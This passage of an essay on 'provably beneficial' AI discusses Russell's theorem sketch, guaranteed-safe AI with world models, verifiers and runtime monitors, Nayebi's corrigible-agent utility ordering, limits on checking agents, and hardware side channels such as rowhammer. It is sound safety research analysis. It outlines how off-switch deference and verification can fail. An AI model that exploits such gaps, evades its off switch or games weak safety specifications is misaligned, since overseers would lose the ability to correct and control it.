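*Human Compatible* sketches the kind of theorem that Russell would eventually like to prove. Its premises describe the machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and the learning algorithms that optimize certain internal rewards, along with "a few more conditions." The conclusion is that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior will be worth nearly as much to humans as the best behavior possible on any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities. This has to remain true however intelligent the components become.

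Russell adds three caveats. The theorem can't guarantee optimal behavior, because even perfect play at Go is probably beyond any machine people could build. It can't guarantee certainty either, because a learning machine may see unlikely and misleading evidence. If a roulette ball landed on zero forty times in a row, the machine would reasonably conclude that the table was rigged, but a fair wheel could produce the same run, with a probability of less than one in 10⁶². Finally, researchers are far from proving any such theorem for a really intelligent machine in the real world.

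The sketch describes the machine in some detail, but it leaves the hardest conditions unstated, those about the people and how their preferences produce their behavior. It also assumes that each component optimizes the reward its designers defined, which Turner disputes for trained networks.

The requirement that the theorem hold at any level of intelligence fits a proposal in Russell's 2017 slides. Researchers would define a formal problem F, assume that the robot can solve it arbitrarily well, and prove that people benefit from the solution. A more capable robot would then solve F better, so it would not be a threat. The social media software is the opposite case, which Russell summed up in later slides as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" CIRL is one candidate for F. Since its human is unlike any real person, Russell also recommended in the slides moving the theory "gradually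 towards reality".

### Checking the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the real machine instead. They want developers to supply a guarantee with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect the world, including what the developers are unsure of. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the machine meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

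For a self-driving car, the specification might include traffic rules and a ban on collisions, and the world model would describe the car, the roads, the weather and other people. During the drive, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a simpler backup system would take over, because switching off a moving car is dangerous.

The makers of the tidying robot could similarly survey 1,000 owners. If 100 said they would hate to have their studies tidied, the true share would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent, far below the break-even point of 25 percent. The robot could also look for labels on the piles and leave the room alone if it found any. The theorem would then be a conditional guarantee supported by evidence. It would still fail if the shop sold the robot mainly to novelists, because the survey would no longer represent the robot's owners.

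Testing without a model gives weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles under the same conditions. That overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37 percent of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million safe miles. The conditions may also change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

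The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide. The highest-ranked one covers everything people might want in every context, which is roughly what a proof based on Russell's first principle would need. The paper also discusses CIRL as a source of specifications and suggests requiring that the machine be "provably beneficial" to the human in the game, but warns that this needs assumptions about how her behavior relates to her preferences. Other specifications are much easier to write, such as one for a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

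Easier specifications can also avoid the assumption that people are rational. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of possible human behaviors, and that the verifier could check the machine against all of them. A proof about a car might cover any pedestrian who moves at up to three meters per second, whatever her goals and however irrational her choices. Engineers can check a speed limit far more easily than a theory of human choice. But this works only for preventing harm. If the model allows the same behaviors no matter what a person wants, the machine can't infer what she wants from her behavior, so it can't learn how to benefit her.

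One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models must be possible. This second reply is only half convincing, because the AI's model could be accurate without people being able to read and check it. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that models of human behavior may have to trade accuracy against readability.

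Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since a regulator can dispute an assumption that a developer has written down. But some approaches require far fewer assumptions than others. Someone who watches a robot and can stop it doesn't have to predict as much as someone who must prove in advance what it will do.

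### How fast does a guarantee weaken?

Assumptions that are slightly wrong need not make a guarantee worthless, as long as the proof shows how much they matter. Suppose the tidying robot's prior is wrong by δ about the share of owners who hate tidying. Each owner who turns out to hate it lowers the total by 40, from +10 to −30, so the average benefit is at least

6 − 40δ

and the robot remains worth having if the error is less than 15 percentage points. The 40 is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which makes such a guarantee most fragile when the stakes are highest. If the worst outcome were −10,000 and the promised average were still 6, an error of 0.06 percentage points could wipe out the benefit.

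Time weakens a guarantee too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a machine that provably meets its specification in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the machine will meet the specification in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee soon disappears:

| Number of steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
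|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in the model will do no harm. But to guarantee a 99 percent probability over 10,000 steps, the developers would need an error rate of about one in a million per step. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a machine run for a limited time and then verifying it again. But ten runs of 1,000 steps are no safer than one run of 10,000 unless developers use the checks between runs to find and correct errors in the world model.

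### Deference without uncertainty

Russell's argument for deference needs the robot to be uncertain about people's preferences in the right way. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead makes deference a goal in itself. The assistant has five utility functions, in order of importance:

1. waiting for the human's decision, which earns a point, while acting or shutting down without her loses one
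2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task well

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the five, and the gaps between the weights are large enough to preserve the order. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without permission would lose the assistant 14 points for deference and gain it at most 13 (8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task). It would gain nothing for the switch, because waiting already keeps the switch working. The assistant therefore waits, whatever it believes about the human's preferences and however often she makes mistakes.

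This removes the error threshold of the off-switch game, but it proves only that the assistant defers, not that people benefit. Nayebi shows that neither implies the other. An assistant that always waits for approval will do harm if people approve bad plans, and one that never waits may happen to do good. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi assumes that shutting down at once is not harmful on average, and that the human switches the assistant off whenever her evidence favors doing so. The proof of benefit therefore requires a rational human, which the proof of deference did not.

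Nayebi also gives a bound for assistants that have learned the five functions imperfectly. The probability that such an assistant acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 2.3. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12 percent. If both are 0.1, it is more than 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Wider gaps reduce C, but larger weights also magnify any mistake in the functions they multiply.

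The model error in this bound is the *largest* error in any possible situation, whereas the abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average. Developers can estimate an average from test cases, but they can't easily show that no untested case has a large error. Over many rounds, the condition for net benefit is stricter, because the assistant's worst expected task utility in a safe round must be at least as high as the highest utility any round allows. By the paper's definitions, this is possible only if every safe round reaches that maximum, and even then the formula leaves no room for error.

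Russell's first principle makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. Nayebi's design, like Carey's verified module, drops the "only", because the assistant ranks deference above what the human wants. It would ask permission before every action and wait for the answer, whether the human was an adult or a toddler.

Nayebi also proves a limit on checking. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program stops, so a checker that worked on every agent could also decide whether every program stops. This rules out a universal test for agents that hackers have altered, for example, but it doesn't prevent engineers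 from proving things about a machine designed to be easy to check. Nayebi argues that checking also becomes practical over a limited number of steps.

### Does anyone need a proof?

Some people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic don't ask for proof of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the demand for such proof in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because whoever writes it might be wrong about how the world works. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. A proof based on the circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But the program can alter that cell without writing to it, by rapidly changing the cells on either side.

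Dalrymple and colleagues also mention attacks on the hardware of verified systems, but conclude that proofs should cover the hardware too. They would start with simple chips and sensors that reveal any tampering, and build larger systems from them. This would close many side channels, but the proofs would still depend on assumptions about physics and on the factory having made the chips as designed, so the proposal doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares.

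Russell makes the same concession about proofs and reality with his example of rigid beams. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how useful an imperfect proof would be now. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they compare AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff, where faulty seat belts are not the problem. In their view, current designs are so far from safe that nobody needs a proof to see it. This argument is about the present state of AI, and it doesn't show that a conditional guarantee would be worthless for a better design.

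### When machines write the proofs

Until recently, verifying even fairly simple software took a great deal of expert labor. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI could take over much of this work, and in mathematics it now produces proofs that almost nobody expected so soon. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

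When OpenAI released its results, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs, but this may not matter for a safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people need to understand only the program that checks a proof, and that program can be a few hundred lines long. A proof too long to read in a lifetime could still show that a machine meets its specification.

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions. Mathematicians agree on the definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this machine benefits people". Lean also cannot test whether Harriet makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, because that requires evidence about her. Easier proofs may even make bad assumptions more dangerous, because an AI searching for a proof of safety will find one soonest where someone has defined safety too weakly.

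Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with the assumptions by proposing specifications, criticizing them, and finding cases where two of them conflict. For the study, it might point out that "better off on average" and "no owner worse off" lead to different decisions about the tenth owner. People would still have to choose between the two specifications.

### An aim for research

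"Provably beneficial" can name an aim even without a finished theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end the CIRL paper by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", which none of their theorems establishes. Russell's slides compare AI with civil engineering. Engineers say they design bridges, without adding that the bridges stay up, and he wants AI researchers to treat benefit to people as part of their job in the same way.

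This aim has been useful because it has helped researchers decide what to do next. The first off-switch theorem assumed that Harriet never made mistakes, so researchers worked out how many she could make before Robbie stopped deferring to her, and later what happens if Robbie knows things that she doesn't. Designers of the tidying robot who pursued this aim would look for a way for it to reach its owner on her flight, or to recognize when an apparent mess is a filing system, instead of settling for an average benefit of 6.

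Provable benefit could still turn out to be the wrong aim. If researchers learn to prove strict limits on harm for powerful machines but make no progress on proving benefit, they would do better to work on the limits first. Dalrymple and colleagues think remote kill switches and verified sensors may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. A kill switch can work without anyone knowing what Harriet prefers, but somebody has to decide when to use it.
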